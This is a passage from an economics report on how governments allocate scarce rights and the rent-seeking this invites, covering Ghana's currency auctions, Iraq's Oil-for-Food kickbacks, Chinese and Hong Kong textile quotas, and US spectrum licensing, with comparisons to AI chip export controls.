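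The low official rate made the shortage worse because exporters had to surrender their earnings at that rate. In 1982, a cocoa exporter got 2.75 cedis for a dollar worth 120. This gave him a strong reason to smuggle the cocoa or keep the dollar abroad, which left fewer dollars for officials to ration.

From 1983 Rawlings's government tried the opposite approach. It raised the official price of a dollar in steps from 2.75 cedis to 90, and the premium fell to 102 percent by September 1986. It then floated the currency. According to Dordunoo, officials thought this was the best way to take the politics out of exchange rates, a sensitive matter in Ghana, where the devaluation of 1971 had helped to bring down a government.

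The Bank of Ghana held the first weekly auction on 19 September 1986. Importers submitted bids through their commercial banks, stating how many dollars they wanted and what they would pay. Suppose the central bank had 10 million dollars to sell, and importers asked for 4 million at 140 cedis, 4 million at 135 and 4 million at 130. The bank would fill the two higher sets of bids and give each importer who had offered 130 half of what they had asked for. The lowest successful bid, called the marginal rate, became the official rate for most other transactions until the next auction.

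At the first auction, every winner paid the marginal rate. From the second auction onwards, each winner paid their own bid, which Ghana called a Dutch auction. In the example, the bank would collect 1,360 million cedis if winners paid their own bids and 1,300 million if they paid the marginal rate. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because importers who must pay their own bids have a reason to bid lower, and bidders under either rule can collude. Importers who had once needed to persuade a committee to get dollars could now get them by outbidding others.

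By the fourteenth auction, in December, the marginal rate had risen from 128 to 152 cedis and the street premium over it had fallen from 41 to 20 percent. But the government had left much of the old rationing in place. Importers of petroleum and essential drugs bought dollars at the fixed rate of 90 through a separate window until February 1987, so in December access to that window was worth 62 cedis a dollar even at the auction price. Importers of some other goods could not bid until the government closed that window. Everyone else needed an import licence until January 1989.

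These rules are probably one reason the premium widened again to 32 percent in 1987. Firms that could bid got dollars more cheaply than those that had to buy on the street, and Dordunoo treats the difference as a surplus that eligible buyers captured. In 1988 the government legalised the street dealers by licensing currency bureaux, but the bureaux could not bid until the spring of 1990, when the central bank began to auction dollars wholesale to banks and bureaux that could resell them freely. The gap between auction and bureau rates disappeared in the last quarter of that year and began to reopen in early 1991.

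Closing the gap took more than 200 auctions and substantial help from foreign governments and lenders, who supplied some of the dollars. The auctions don't account for the whole fall in the premium. Most of it came before 1986, when officials still set the rate themselves, and the government was also bringing its budget under control. Dordunoo does not measure bribery, but his figures show that the sum a bribe-payer could hope to gain on each dollar fell almost to zero, which is a strong reason to expect fewer bribes.

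Critics blamed the devaluations for Ghana's inflation. Chhibber and Shafik dispute this in *Exchange reform, parallel markets, and inflation in Africa*, using a model of the economy estimated with Ghanaian data. There is good reason to think they are right, because where importers already charge customers the street price, a higher official rate mainly cuts the importers' profit, as India's devaluation did in 1966.

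Zambia's government gave up on its auction much sooner. The kwacha fell steeply after weekly sales began in October 1985. In May 1987 President Kenneth Kaunda broke with the International Monetary Fund, abandoned the auction and fixed the rate again. Aron and Elbadawi, in *Parallel markets, the foreign exchange auction, and exchange rate unification in Zambia*, found that the street premium remained high despite aggressive attempts at reform. Ghana's officials had already imposed most of the devaluation before their first sale, so the weekly results brought smaller shocks, which may have helped the auction survive politically.

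### Why Iraq wanted a low price for its oil

The governments of Ghana and Venezuela sold dollars below the market price, and the buyers kept the difference. In Iraq, the government wanted its oil to be priced below the market.

The United Nations imposed sanctions on Iraq after it invaded Kuwait in 1990. From December 1996 the Oil-for-Food Programme let Iraq export oil again if buyers paid a fair market price into a UN-controlled account, which could pay only for humanitarian goods and other approved purposes. Iraq chose who bought the oil and who supplied the goods. It sold 64.2 billion dollars of oil to 248 companies and bought 34.5 billion dollars of goods from 3,614 companies. These totals come from *Manipulation of the Oil-for-Food Programme by the Iraqi Regime* (2005), the final report of the Independent Inquiry Committee led by Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve.

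Buyers paid the official price of Iraqi oil into a UN account, which Saddam Hussein's government could not spend freely. Unlike a chip maker, Iraq therefore could not openly take the rent by charging more. It gained by keeping the official price low, because buyers could secretly return some of what they saved.

At first Iraq used its oil sales to seek political support. It favoured companies from countries it considered friendly, above all permanent members of the Security Council that might vote to ease the sanctions. Russian companies bought almost a third of the oil, and French companies bought the second-largest share. From about mid-1998 a council of senior ministers refused direct sales to American, British and Japanese firms. Iraq also gave "special" allocations to politicians, activists and parties abroad, many of whom knew nothing about oil. They sold these to established traders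 at a premium. Paul Heaton's *Oil for What?* (2005) found that countries with seats on the Security Council received more of the contracts, although he doubted that anyone would ever prove conclusively that Iraq was trading oil for votes. Presenting his results at the United Nations, Volcker said that "the politicization of the process" stood out as much as individual corruption.

In autumn 2000 Iraq proposed to the UN that oil buyers pay 1.5 euros a barrel into an Iraqi account. The United States, Britain and France rejected this, and Iraq then demanded surcharges secretly. Its State Oil Marketing Organization kept a database of what each buyer owed and generally refused to load more oil for companies in arrears. Iraq first demanded 10 cents a barrel, tried 50 cents at the end of 2000, then settled for 25 to 30 cents and later 15. The 50-cent demand drove away many of the regular buyers.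 Four trading firms, Bayoil, Taurus, Glencore and Vitol, then financed more than 60 percent of the oil, mostly through intermediaries. The inquiry found that Iraq had received surcharges on contracts they financed, but all four denied knowingly paying the Iraqi government.

Small sums per barrel mattered because the cargoes were large. The UN's oil experts, known as the overseers, thought a middleman might fairly earn 5 cents a barrel, or about 75,000 dollars on an average cargo, which implies about 1.5 million barrels. In late September 2001 the premium over the official price was about 40 cents a barrel, or 600,000 dollars a cargo. After a surcharge of 25 cents a barrel, or 375,000 dollars, the intermediaries would still have had 225,000 dollars to share, three times what the overseers considered reasonable.

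### How the UN lost control of the buyers

Iraq's standard sales contract required buyers to refine the oil themselves. Enforcing this clause would have kept out most of the middlemen. But when Italy asked in 1996 whether buyers could resell the oil, the Security Council committee that supervised the sanctions replied that nothing in the resolution prohibited it. The Independent Inquiry Committee's *Management of the Oil-for-Food Programme* (2005) describes how Iraq then moved from selling directly to refiners to selling through traders, and later through small firms that sold to the traders. One overseer told the Security Council committee in 2001 that many of these firms had no equipment beyond a telephone and a fax machine.

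The UN had an early warning in November 1998, when the trade newsletter *Platts Oilgram News* reported that Iraq's oil looked underpriced and that the combination of low prices and unknown middlemen could allow kickbacks. A recently retired overseer, Maurice Lorenz, had told its reporter that the price was too low. One of the two remaining overseers dismissed the article as groundless. He later told the inquiry that his doubts about the reporter came from an American oilman who frequently pressed the overseers for lower prices.

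The overseers later proposed requirements for buyers, such as $100 million in assets, proven trading experience and a registration fee. The UN had left decisions about eligibility to its member states, and there were 735 approved buyers from 77 countries. A French official recalled that Britain had registered about 100 of them, many of which seemed to be unknown individuals, but British officials said they could not remove a company without evidence of wrongdoing. The sanctions committee acted only by consensus. When the United States proposed stricter registration in March 2001, France, China and Russia objected, and the committee never adopted it. BIS would likewise learn little about who will use AI chips from a licence that names a small reseller as the buyer.

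Iraq also approached the people who were supposed to check its sales. One overseer, Michel Tellings, said that in November 2000 Iraq's oil minister asked for his help on pricing and added that "we don't forget our friends". Tellings took this as a bribe offer and declined the accompanying dinner invitation. An inspector at the loading terminal accepted a bribe to let a tanker take on extra oil, a scheme that two companies used twice before the ship's captain alerted the authorities. The inquiry also concluded that Benon Sevan, who ran the programme for the UN, had corruptly received oil allocations, which Sevan denied. The UN's bank had better information than the inspectors because it also financed many of the oil buyers. It knew which traders were behind the shell companies but kept this from the UN at the traders' request.

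### Setting the price afterwards

The remaining option was to reduce the premium itself. Until late 2001 Iraq and the overseers normally agreed a pricing formula at the end of each month for the month ahead. If the market then rose, the buyer's profit rose too, but if it fell, Iraq could ask for a lower price. Between December 2000 and July 2001 Iraq asked 19 times to lower the price and only three times to raise it. Buyers could also decline to collect the oil when the profit was too small, so they risked little.

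Britain tried to approve prices for only ten days at a time, then joined the United States in proposing fifteen. Russia and China objected. In October 2001 Britain and the United States used the consensus rule to get around the deadlock. They withheld approval of each month's price formula until the month was over, then judged it against actual market prices. Buyers could no longer count on a profit when they signed a contract.

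Hsieh and Moretti (2006), in *Did Iraq Cheat the United Nations?*, provide the best measure of what changed. They could not simply compare Iraqi oil with other crude, because oils differ in quality and normally sell at different prices. So they measured the gap between Iraqi oil and its close substitutes before the programme, and treated only the widening of that gap as underpricing:

underpricing = (substitute price − Iraqi price) during the programme − (substitute price − Iraqi price) before it.

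Researchers found that Iraq significantly underpriced its oil, and that the underpricing shrank when the UN tightened the pricing rules. Their central estimate is that Iraq collected 1.3 billion dollars in bribes this way, about 2 percent of its oil revenue.

That estimate of 1.3 billion dollars is nearly six times the 228.8 million dollars of surcharges that Volcker's inquiry found. The inquiry relied largely on payments in Iraqi and bank records, and Iraq collected surcharges for only two years. Hsieh and Moretti inferred the bribes from the price gap over the whole programme, including the years when Iraq was using cheap oil to reward its friends. Some of the gap also went to middlemen, and some may have compensated buyers for legal risk. The overseers themselves agreed to a discount in December 2000 to win back nervous refiners. The 1.3 billion is therefore better evidence of how much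 rent the low price created than of how much cash reached Baghdad.

How much harm the new pricing did is also in dispute. The economist Alan Krueger (not the Anne Krueger of the Indian estimates) reported in a newspaper column, *Adding Up the Oil-for-Food Payoffs* (2005), that Moretti thought it had reduced bribery "at essentially no cost". But Iraq's exports fell sharply from December 2001 and stayed low for much of 2002, which meant less money for food and medicine. The overseers thought that contract holders were refusing to collect oil unless they could still make 30 to 45 cents a barrel. If so, the new pricing reduced the rent as intended, but exports suffered because Iraq had given the contracts to people who wanted only the rent, and the pricing rule did nothing to replace them. By autumn 2002 demand had fallen so far that Iraq dropped the surcharge.

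### Padded invoices and smuggled oil

Most of the illicit money came from imports. From mid-1999 Iraq made suppliers pay for transporting goods inland from the port of Umm Qasr, at rates far above the real cost. A year later it added a general charge of about 10 percent, which it called an after-sales service fee. Suppliers could recover the charge by raising their prices, so a firm selling 10 million dollars' worth of goods could bill the UN account for 11 million and send the extra million to Iraq. The method was again an overstated invoice, but here the government used it to take dollars from an account it did not control.

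The transport fees brought in 530 million dollars and the service fees 1.02 billion. With the oil surcharges, the total was about 1.8 billion. Iraq received kickbacks on contracts with 2,253 companies, well over half of its suppliers. Independent Inquiry Committee investigators stressed that some of these companies may not have known about the payments, because agents or later buyers could have made them. When confronted with the evidence, some suppliers blamed local agents, some said they had thought the fees were legitimate and some disputed the documents. Others admitted paying and said that everyone who did business with Iraq had to.

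According to a summary of the inquiry's findings on ReliefWeb, the UN's humanitarian information service, Iraq smuggled 10.99 billion dollars' worth of oil outside the programme, about six times what it made by manipulating the contracts. Thousands of trucks crossed the border with little or no inspection, and the UN's inspectors had authority to check only the oil and goods the programme covered.

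## Textile export quotas in China

Under the Oil-for-Food Programme, the UN set the rules and Iraq chose the buyers. The Multi-Fibre Arrangement, which governed much of the world's clothing trade for three decades, divided control in a similar way. Rich countries limited how much cloth and clothing each poorer country could sell them, and the exporting country's government decided which of its firms could use the quota. A government sharing out a national cap on AI chips, such as those in the diffusion rule, would face much the same decision.

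### Who set the limits

The arrangement grew out of limits that the United States placed on Japanese textiles in the 1950s, and from 1974 it covered much of the developing world. Importing countries negotiated a separate agreement with each supplier, and the limits applied to narrow categories such as men's cotton coats. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, notes that importing countries let exporting countries run the quotas so that the limits would look voluntary. This let the exporters charge more for scarce goods, which partly compensated them for accepting the limits.

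A 1995 agreement required the United States, the European Union and Canada to remove the quotas in four steps, the last on 1 January 2005. They mostly kept quotas on the products they most wanted to protect until the last step. China could not benefit until it joined the World Trade Organization in late 2001. Brambilla, Khandelwal and Schott found that American quotas on China were more likely to limit exports than those on other countries, and grew more slowly than most. China also had less freedom to move unused quota between products or years. Permission to export was therefore especially valuable in China.

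### How China shared out its quota

China officially gave export quota to firms that had used their quota the year before, a form of grandfathering, but officials often departed from this rule. *Trade Liberalization and Embedded Institutional Reform* (Khandelwal, Schott and Wei, 2013), drawing on Thomas Moore's *China in the World Market*, describes rampant political favouritism in the 1980s. Firms run by people with ties to the army received quota in return for supporting the government, and received more in 1989 after the army backed the government during the Tiananmen crisis. The trade ministry also gave quota to provincial authorities to spread textile manufacturing around the country.

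Firms could not legally sell their quota, but a black market grew up in the 1980s. The ban also meant some quota went unused. The government responded by enforcing the past-performance rule more strictly and trying to keep quota away from firms that manufactured nothing. People in the trade generally believe this shrank the black market, though few exporters will discuss illegal sales. The trade ministry kept a good deal of control. China Law & Practice's *Administration of Involuntary Textile Quotas Measures* (2002) records that the ministry had the authority to interpret the quota regulation that took effect in January 2002.

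From 2000 the government auctioned up to 30 percent of the quota for some products. One exporter's complaint suggests that these sales left much of the rent with the winners. Gui Mingjun, who ran a small trading company in Ningbo, said that quota for one type of sock had cost 1 dollar a dozen in a government tender and then resold for as much as 5 dollars. The socks cost 2 dollars a dozen to make. At those prices a tender winner could earn up to 4 dollars a dozen by reselling the quota, without exporting anything.

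Officials decided which firms could take part in the tenders, and Khandelwal and colleagues could not discover how they chose. If any exporter could have bid, competition should have pushed the tender price close to the resale price, unless demand jumped afterwards. In the South China Morning Post's *Quota speculation in China hurting private-sector firms*, Gui said that trading companies linked to ministries usually received a large share of the quota because of their size and long history, and that newer firms had to buy from them. The commerce ministry said in the same article that it was studying the complaints but would not confirm that speculation existed. In the newspaper's *New export quota rules hailed for small firms*, an economist at Hong Kong's Trade and Development Council also said that only large, established companies had received quota in the past.

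### The end of the quotas

The abrupt end of the last quotas gave Khandelwal and colleagues a natural experiment, an outside event that changes conditions for some goods but not for similar ones. In 2004, for example, Chinese firms needed quota to sell men's cotton pyjamas to buyers in the United States and Canada but not in the European Union. If Chinese factories became more efficient or pyjamas went out of fashion, exports to all three markets should change, but the end of the quota would affect only exports to the United States and Canada.

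They found 359 products like this and used Chinese customs records to follow each firm's exports. For any outcome, such as a group of firms' market share, they calculated

effect = (change in 2005 − change in 2004) for quota-bound exports − (change in 2005 − change in 2004) for quota-free exports.

The value of quota-bound exports rose 119 percent in 2005, against 29 percent for quota-free exports, so the quotas had been restricting trade.

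To judge whether officials had given quota to the best firms, Khandelwal and colleagues worked out what should have happened when the quotas ended if China had been auctioning all of them. A fixed licence fee per shirt raises the cheapest producer's costs by the largest percentage. Suppose one firm can make and ship a shirt for 3 dollars and another for 6, and each pays 1 dollar per shirt for quota. Abolishing the quota cuts the first firm's costs by 25 percent and the second's by 14 percent. Under the economists' assumption about how buyers respond to prices, the cheaper firm's sales would rise about 70 percent relative to the other's. The most efficient existing exporters should therefore drive the growth in trade. Newcomers should be less efficient firms that could not afford the fee before, and they should charge more than existing exporters.

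The opposite happened. The table shows changes in shares of export quantity, in percentage points, minus the changes in quota-free exports. An existing exporter is a firm that was already selling that product to that market.

| | State-owned firms | Private Chinese firms | Foreign-owned firms | All firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing exporters | −10.6 | −1.3 | −0.3 | −12.2 |
| Exporters adding the product or market | −1.1 | +7.1 | +5.6 | +11.6 |
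| Firms new to exporting | −0.3 | +3.5 | +0.5 | +3.7 |
| Firms that stopped | −2.7 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −3.1 |
| Total | −14.7 | +9.2 | +5.5 | 0 |

Changes of 3.1 points or less are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The existing exporters with the largest shares lost the most, and most of the firms that gained were private ones that already exported something else. They evidently knew how to sell abroad but had lacked the quota for that product.

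The newcomers also charged less. Prices of quota-bound goods fell by about 19 percent relative to quota-free goods, and 58 percent of that fall came from cheaper sellers entering and more expensive ones leaving. Harrigan and Barrows (2006), in *Testing the Theory of Trade Policy*, found that the prices of quota-limited American imports from China fell by 38 percent, while prices of other goods barely moved.

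Prices might have fallen because the clothes were worse, so Khandelwal and colleagues adjusted for quality by treating a garment that outsold others at the same price as better made. The relative price fall shrank to about 15 percent, but the share due to firms entering and leaving rose to 68 percent. They also considered whether the old exporters had lost ground only because their factories were full, which is unlikely because those firms had known for ten years when the quotas would end. The same comparison a year earlier showed no similar shift from state-owned to private firms.

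Firms may also have rushed out exports in 2005 to earn a bigger share of any new quota, much as Indian firms had built unused factory capacity. The United States and the European Union did bring back limits on some products that year. Excluding the products that the United States restricted again did not change the results, but the economists could not identify those that the European Union restricted.

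### What the wrong firms cost

The productivity lost to the quota system depends on how much more productive the excluded firms were. Khandelwal and colleagues could not measure the productivity of individual quota holders because the customs records could rarely be matched to the government's factory survey, so they used averages for each type of ownership. State-owned textile exporters were about a fifth as productive as private Chinese ones and a third as productive as foreign-owned ones. They applied these averages to the shifts in market share and estimated that ending the quotas raised productivity by about 21 percent.

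To find out how much of that gain came from replacing the officials' choices, they modeled the industry under three systems, choosing the model's settings to match facts such as the share of Chinese textile firms that exported (44 percent). The average productivity of exporters, weighted by market share, was 4.21 on the model's scale with no quotas and 3.43 with quotas sold to the highest bidders.

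The third system approximated how officials actually allocated quotas, which nobody outside the ministry knew. The economists gave each firm a score for political connections. The best-connected firm then received the market share that the most productive firm would have won at auction, the second best-connected received the next largest share, and so on. If connections had matched productivity perfectly, the result would have been the same as an auction. The weaker the match, the more low-priced new sellers should enter when quotas end. The model reproduced the 68 percent found in the data when the correlation between connections and productivity was only 0.15, which gave an average productivity of 1.51.

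Abolishing the politically allocated quotas therefore raised productivity by 4.21 − 1.51 = 2.70. Replacing political allocation with an auction would have achieved 3.43 − 1.51 = 1.92 of this, or 71 percent, and removing the limit on exports accounts for the other 29 percent. An auction would therefore have provided about 15 percentage points of the 21 percent productivity gain without raising the limit on exports to the United States. The estimate excludes whatever firms spent on lobbying and bribes, so the waste Krueger described would be an additional loss.

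Resale is the main weakness in this estimate. Suppose a private factory sewed shirts in 2004 and shipped them under a state trading company's quota. Customs would have recorded the trading company as the exporter. In 2005 the factory could ship under its own name and would look like a new, cheaper rival, although the same people were sewing the same shirts. Gui's account suggests that this was common. Khandelwal and colleagues calculate that even if they had overstated the role of new firms threefold, the allocation system would still account for more than half of the gain, but the gain would be much smaller. Their model also produces a total gain of nearly 180 percent, far above the 21 percent they estimated from the data. The 71 percent is therefore more reliable than the 15 points, though both depend on an assumption about how officials behaved.

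Officials may have had other aims, such as creating jobs in poorer provinces. In that case, the figures measure the efficiency lost in pursuing those aims.

### Hong Kong's open market

Hong Kong also gave its quota free to past exporters, but let them sell it. It was the largest foreign supplier of textiles to the United States, and in 1980 it had 3,541 quota holders. *Import Quotas on Textiles* (Morkre 1984), a staff study for the US Federal Trade Commission, describes the resulting market. Holders could transfer quota permanently, along with the claim to future allocations, or transfer it for one year and keep that claim. Middlemen arranged deals, and firms advertised for quota in the newspapers. Holders made 12,103 temporary transfers of American quota in 1979, about 46 every working day.

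These sales provide an unusually direct measure of quota rent, because competition should push the price of quota to the gap between what American importers paid and what the garment cost to make. Average prices in 1980 varied widely:

| Garment | Quota price per piece | Price the importer paid, including quota | Quota's share of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wool sweaters | $3.34 | $7.22 | 46% |
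| Cotton trousers | $1.73 | $5.26 | 33% |
| Cotton sweaters | $1.67 | $6.11 | 27% |
| Men's woven cotton shirts | $0.42 | $3.66 | 11% |
| Woven cotton blouses | $0.06 | $3.44 | 2% |

Hong Kong shipped 5.74 million dozen cotton trousers to the United States that year. The quota price averaged 20.81 dollars a dozen, which made the trouser quota worth 119 million dollars. Morkre estimated that the quota for nine groups of garments was worth 218 million dollars in total, or 23 percent of what importers paid for the garments. Officials had collected the prices through informal inquiries and some months were missing, so he also gave a range of 179 to 254 million. The price of trouser quota rose from 10 to 50 dollars a dozen between March and September.

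American importers paid this rent and eventually passed it on to their customers. The quota holders in Hong Kong kept it whether they sold their quota or used it, because a holder who made his own trousers charged the same price as a manufacturer who had bought quota. Neither government collected any of it. Morkre calculated that the United States could have collected the 218 million dollars by auctioning import licences, without changing the amount of clothing it let in.

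Resale should lead to the same firms producing as an auction would, because every exporter faces the same price for permission and the most efficient ones can afford to buy the most. Nobody tested this for Hong Kong as Khandelwal and colleagues did for China, but the available evidence tends to support it. Firms used nearly all of the quota in the scarce categories, and the four largest holders never had more than half of any of the ten categories that Morkre examined. If a few holders had controlled the market, they would probably have left some quota unused to keep prices high.

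In March 1978 a British Foreign and Commonwealth Office file, *Effect of GATT Multi-Fibre Arrangement (MFA) on Hong Kong*, included a Chinese-language press report complaining that long-standing holders were charging buyers extra for quota. Hong Kong's government tried to stop firms from living off quota sales alone. Under its 1998 rules, set out in the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Hong Kong's Textiles Quota Allocation System*, it could cut the next year's allocation of any holder that temporarily transferred half or more of its quota in a group of products. Morkre had warned that such penalties could push holders to make clothes that another firm could have made more cheaply. Newcomers could apply for leftover quota but could not resell it.

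When the temporary limits returned in 2005, China gave every garment maker a chance of receiving quota but again banned all trading in it. The economist at the Trade and Development Council welcomed both changes and said that trading had inflated garment prices. Opening the allocation to new firms addressed the problem that Khandelwal and colleagues later measured. The trading ban probably did little to lower prices, because the scarcity came from the export limits. The ban also left efficient firms that had too little quota with no legal way to buy more from firms that had too much.

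## Radio spectrum licences in the United States and India

Khandelwal and colleagues had to model an auction because China never held one. Radio spectrum, the range of frequencies that carry broadcasts and phone calls, allows a more direct comparison because governments have tried several ways of allocating it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting and telephones, awarded licences after hearings, then by lottery, and since 1994 mostly by auction. India gave out mobile phone licences first come, first served in 2008. Spectrum is scarce partly because transmitters on the same frequency in the same place interfere with each other, and partly because regulators decide which frequencies to open and how many firms may use them. Those decisions affect what each licence is worth.

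### Hearings in the public interest

From 1927 the United States gave out licences for free. When several applicants wanted the same frequency in the same place, the regulator held a comparative hearing, a proceeding much like a trial, and chose the one it thought would best serve the "public interest". Applicants spent heavily on lawyers and engineers to write applications, argue cases and lobby. *Auctioning Spectrum Rights* (Kwerel and Strack, 2001), an FCC staff paper, calls this spending largely unproductive for society. Hearings took 720 days on average, compared with 412 for lotteries and 233 for auctions, according to FCC figures in RCR Wireless' *Spectrum Auctions Work, FCC Tells Congress in 42-Page Report*. The comparison is rough because the licences differed and the FCC produced these averages while defending its new auctions.

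The public interest standard was vague enough to hide favouritism. In 1957 the FCC gave a Miami television channel to a subsidiary of National Airlines, although its own hearing examiner had recommended another applicant. The next year congressional investigators disclosed that Commissioner Richard Mack had accepted loans from a lawyer lobbying for the airline. Mack resigned, and prosecutors charged both men with conspiracy. The first jury could not agree, and a second acquitted the lawyer. The FCC still took the channel from the airline and gave it to another company.

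Critics proposed charging for licences as early as 1927, and from the 1970s administrations of both parties regularly asked Congress to allow it, but Congress refused until 1993. Ronald Coase, the economist whose 1959 article made the case for selling frequencies, thought officials had never seriously considered the idea. Hazlett (1998), in *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users*, argues instead that politicians gained from free licences. He cites an estimate that about 80 percent of the profits of VHF television stations came from the licences themselves. The US constitution stops officials from dictating what broadcasters say, but a station with such a valuable licence on vague terms will act on officials' hints about its programmes. If Hazlett is right, officials were collecting part of the rent as favourable coverage, without bribes.

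Defenders of the hearings said that broadcasters provided public service in return for free licences. Hazlett answers that a government can write any obligation into a licence and auction it, and that hearings had not produced the promised programmes. When Congress finally permitted auctions, it excluded over-the-air radio and television, the services whose content politicians cared about most. The exclusion fits Hazlett's explanation better than Coase's, though it doesn't settle what legislators' motives were.

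### The cellular lotteries

In the early 1980s the FCC had to award more than 1,400 licences for mobile phone networks, two in each of 734 local markets. It held hearings for the first 30 markets. Between 1984 and 1989 it awarded the other 1,408 licences by lottery, which Congress had authorised in 1981. Each citizen could enter once per market and had to show that they had the money and technical ability to build a network.

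Applicants could easily pass that test by paying firms known as application mills to produce the engineering plans and financial documents. The FCC received nearly 400,000 applications, or about 280 for each licence. One mill, ANC, had a television personality as its spokesman and sold its services through 148 brokers. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Filings Show ANC Was Warned on Cellular Ads*, it had taken in about 20 million dollars before a judge put it into temporary receivership. The Federal Trade Commission, which had sued the company, said ANC's advertising glossed over the losses most new operators would make at first.

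Thomas Hazlett and Robert Michaels studied the cost of these lotteries in a 1993 article, and Hazlett's later paper puts the waste at between 500 million and 1 billion dollars, or roughly 1,250 to 2,500 dollars per application. Applicants spent less than the full rent, contrary to Krueger's model. Hazlett estimates that the Treasury lost several times as much by giving the licences away as applicants spent trying to win them. The limit of one entry per person probably kept the spending down.

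Promoters found a partial way round the limit. If a hundred applicants agree to share whatever any of them wins, the group's odds stay the same, but each member gets a better chance of a smaller sum, which makes cautious people more willing to enter. The FCC banned one form of these agreements, and applicants linked to a firm called The Cellular Corporation replaced it with "risk-sharing" contracts that covered thousands of rural applications in 1988 and 1989. An administrative law judge dismissed some of the applications as part of "a massive scam". RCR Wireless' *FCC Grants RSA Permits Once Called Lottery Scam* reports that the FCC later reversed the decision and agreed to grant 19 applications.

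The FCC told Congress in 1997 that some licence winners had "no intention of providing service to the public" and wanted only to sell their licences (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *History of the Federal Communications Commission's Spectrum Auction Authority*, 2026). A 1994 article on spectrum sales by John McMillan made famous the case of a group of dentists who won the licence for Cape Cod and promptly sold it to a telephone company for 41 million dollars.

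These sales moved licences to firms that could use them, as Hong Kong's market did with quotas. But a phone company wants neighbouring territories, and Kwerel and Strack point out that each small owner can hold out for a high price once the buyer has acquired the surrounding licences. Assembling a regional network from hundreds of lottery winners could take years.

Lobbying survived too. It could not influence the draw, but it could change who was eligible. Three partnerships that won rural licences failed to qualify under the foreign-ownership rules of the time. After what RCR Wireless describes as a high-profile lobbying effort, Congress passed a law that named their case and required the FCC to award them licences for a fee. The law, *47 USC 1106*, also prevented rivals from petitioning against the partnerships' amended applications.

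### How a spectrum auction works

The FCC held its first auction in July 1994, using a design called the simultaneous ascending auction. It sold ten nationwide licences for 617 million dollars in 47 rounds over five days.

1. Each applicant files a short form and makes an upfront payment. The payment limits how much spectrum it can bid for.
2. The FCC opens every licence at once. In each round, bidders can raise the highest bid on any licence they want.
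3. After the round, the FCC publishes the highest bids and sets the minimum for the next round.
4. Bidders that do too little bidding lose some of their right to bid later, so nobody can wait silently until the end.
5. Bidding stays open on all the licences until a round passes with no new bid on any of them.
6. Winners make a down payment and disclose their ownership and financing in detail. Rivals can object before the FCC grants the licences.

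Suppose two similar licences are for sale and three firms each want one. A licence is worth $100 million to one firm, $80 million to another and $60 million to the third. A firm outbid on one licence can switch to the cheaper one, so the two prices rise together. The third firm drops out at about $60 million, and the other two each pay roughly that. If the FCC sold the licences one after the other, each firm would have to guess the price of the second while bidding on the first.

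Officials would have struggled to set these prices themselves. Early auction receipts far exceeded the predictions of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) and almost every other forecaster. The FCC says in its latest budget request that its auctions have raised over 233.5 billion dollars, at a cost of less than 2.8 billion. Its authority to hold them lapsed in March 2023 while legislators argued over the terms of renewal, and Congress restored it in July 2025. The CBO (2025) expects the renewal to bring in another 85 billion dollars by 2034.

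Kwerel and Strack argue that auction winners do not pass the cost on to customers, as opponents feared, because a firm charges what the market will bear whether its licence was free or expensive, since it could sell the licence either way. American experience supports this. Operators that got cellular licences free charged no less than those that had bought theirs, just as Indian importers with cheap licences had kept the saving. More spectrum and more competitors do lower prices. Hazlett, Muñoz and Avanzini (2011), in *What Really Matters in Spectrum Allocation Design*, therefore criticise economists and officials for paying too much attention to revenue, when most of the benefit to consumers comes from the services. A government that held back frequencies to push up the bids would raise more money but leave its citizens worse off.

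### How bidders got round the rules

Because the auctions were open, rivals could use their bids to communicate. If two firms each value two licences at 100 million dollars apiece, competition drives the total price to about 200 million. If they agree to take one each and stop bidding, they may pay little more than the opening bids. Cramton and Schwartz (2000), in *Collusive Bidding*, describe how firms used bids to propose such a division and to punish rivals who ignored it.

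In the 1996–97 US sale of the D, E and F blocks of mobile phone spectrum, some bidders signalled to rivals by putting the number of a market in the last digits of a bid. In the best-known exchange, US West was competing with a smaller company, McLeod, for market 378, which was Rochester, Minnesota. US West bid 313,378 dollars and 62,378 dollars for two Iowa licences that McLeod had been winning unopposed, and McLeod stopped bidding on Rochester. Cramton and Schwartz (2002), in *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, found that only a small fraction of bidders in the sale commonly used codes and retaliation, but that these bidders won more than 40 percent of the spectrum and paid significantly less for it.

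The FCC responded by making bidders choose from a list of nine preset increases, which left no spare digits for messages. In later auctions it also hid who made each bid. The Justice Department sued three bidders in 1998, and they settled by agreeing not to use such codes. A sealed-bid auction, the kind used for some pollution permits, also stops bidders from sending messages through their bids, but they learn less about what the licences are worth.

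Other winners could not pay. The FCC reserved the C block, which it sold in 1996, for smaller companies and let them pay 10 percent down and the rest over ten years. Under those terms, a firm that bids 100 million dollars risks only 10 million. If the licence rises in value to 150 million, the firm gains 50 million. If the value falls to 40 million, the firm can go bankrupt and leave the government with most of the loss. Bidders with little to lose will therefore bid high. The C block sold for 9.27 billion dollars even after Hazlett subtracted early defaults, while the D, E and F blocks, which together had the same amount of spectrum in the same 493 markets, sold for 2.5 billion months later. Signalling and the smaller size of the later licences explain some of the difference, but easy credit probably explains more.

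The biggest C-block winner, NextWave, bid about 4.7 billion dollars, paid roughly 500 million and filed for bankruptcy in 1998. The FCC cancelled its licences and resold them in 2001 for about 16 billion. In 2003 the Supreme Court ruled that bankruptcy law forbade the FCC to take a licence away merely because its holder had not paid, so the resale collapsed. The FCC learned to collect the money before issuing a licence, and it stopped offering instalments. Under the rules in the FCC's *Auction of Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Licenses Closes* (2026), winners pay 20 percent within about two weeks and the rest two weeks after that. The FCC does not review a winner's detailed application until it has the full sum. A bidder that defaults owes any shortfall between its bid and the winning bid when the licence is next sold, plus 20 percent of the lower of the two bids.

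Bidders have also misused discounts meant for small businesses. In an auction that ended in January 2015, Northstar and SNR won 702 of the 1,611 licences sold. Each certified that its revenues were small enough to earn 25 percent off, which would have saved them about 3.3 billion dollars on bids of more than 13 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Spectrum* (2026) reports that the FCC read their contracts and found that the satellite television company DISH had supplied about 98 percent of the money for their bids, held 85 percent of the equity in each and had contracts to manage the building and running of their networks. DISH was also bidding through its own subsidiary, so it was backing three seemingly separate bidders.

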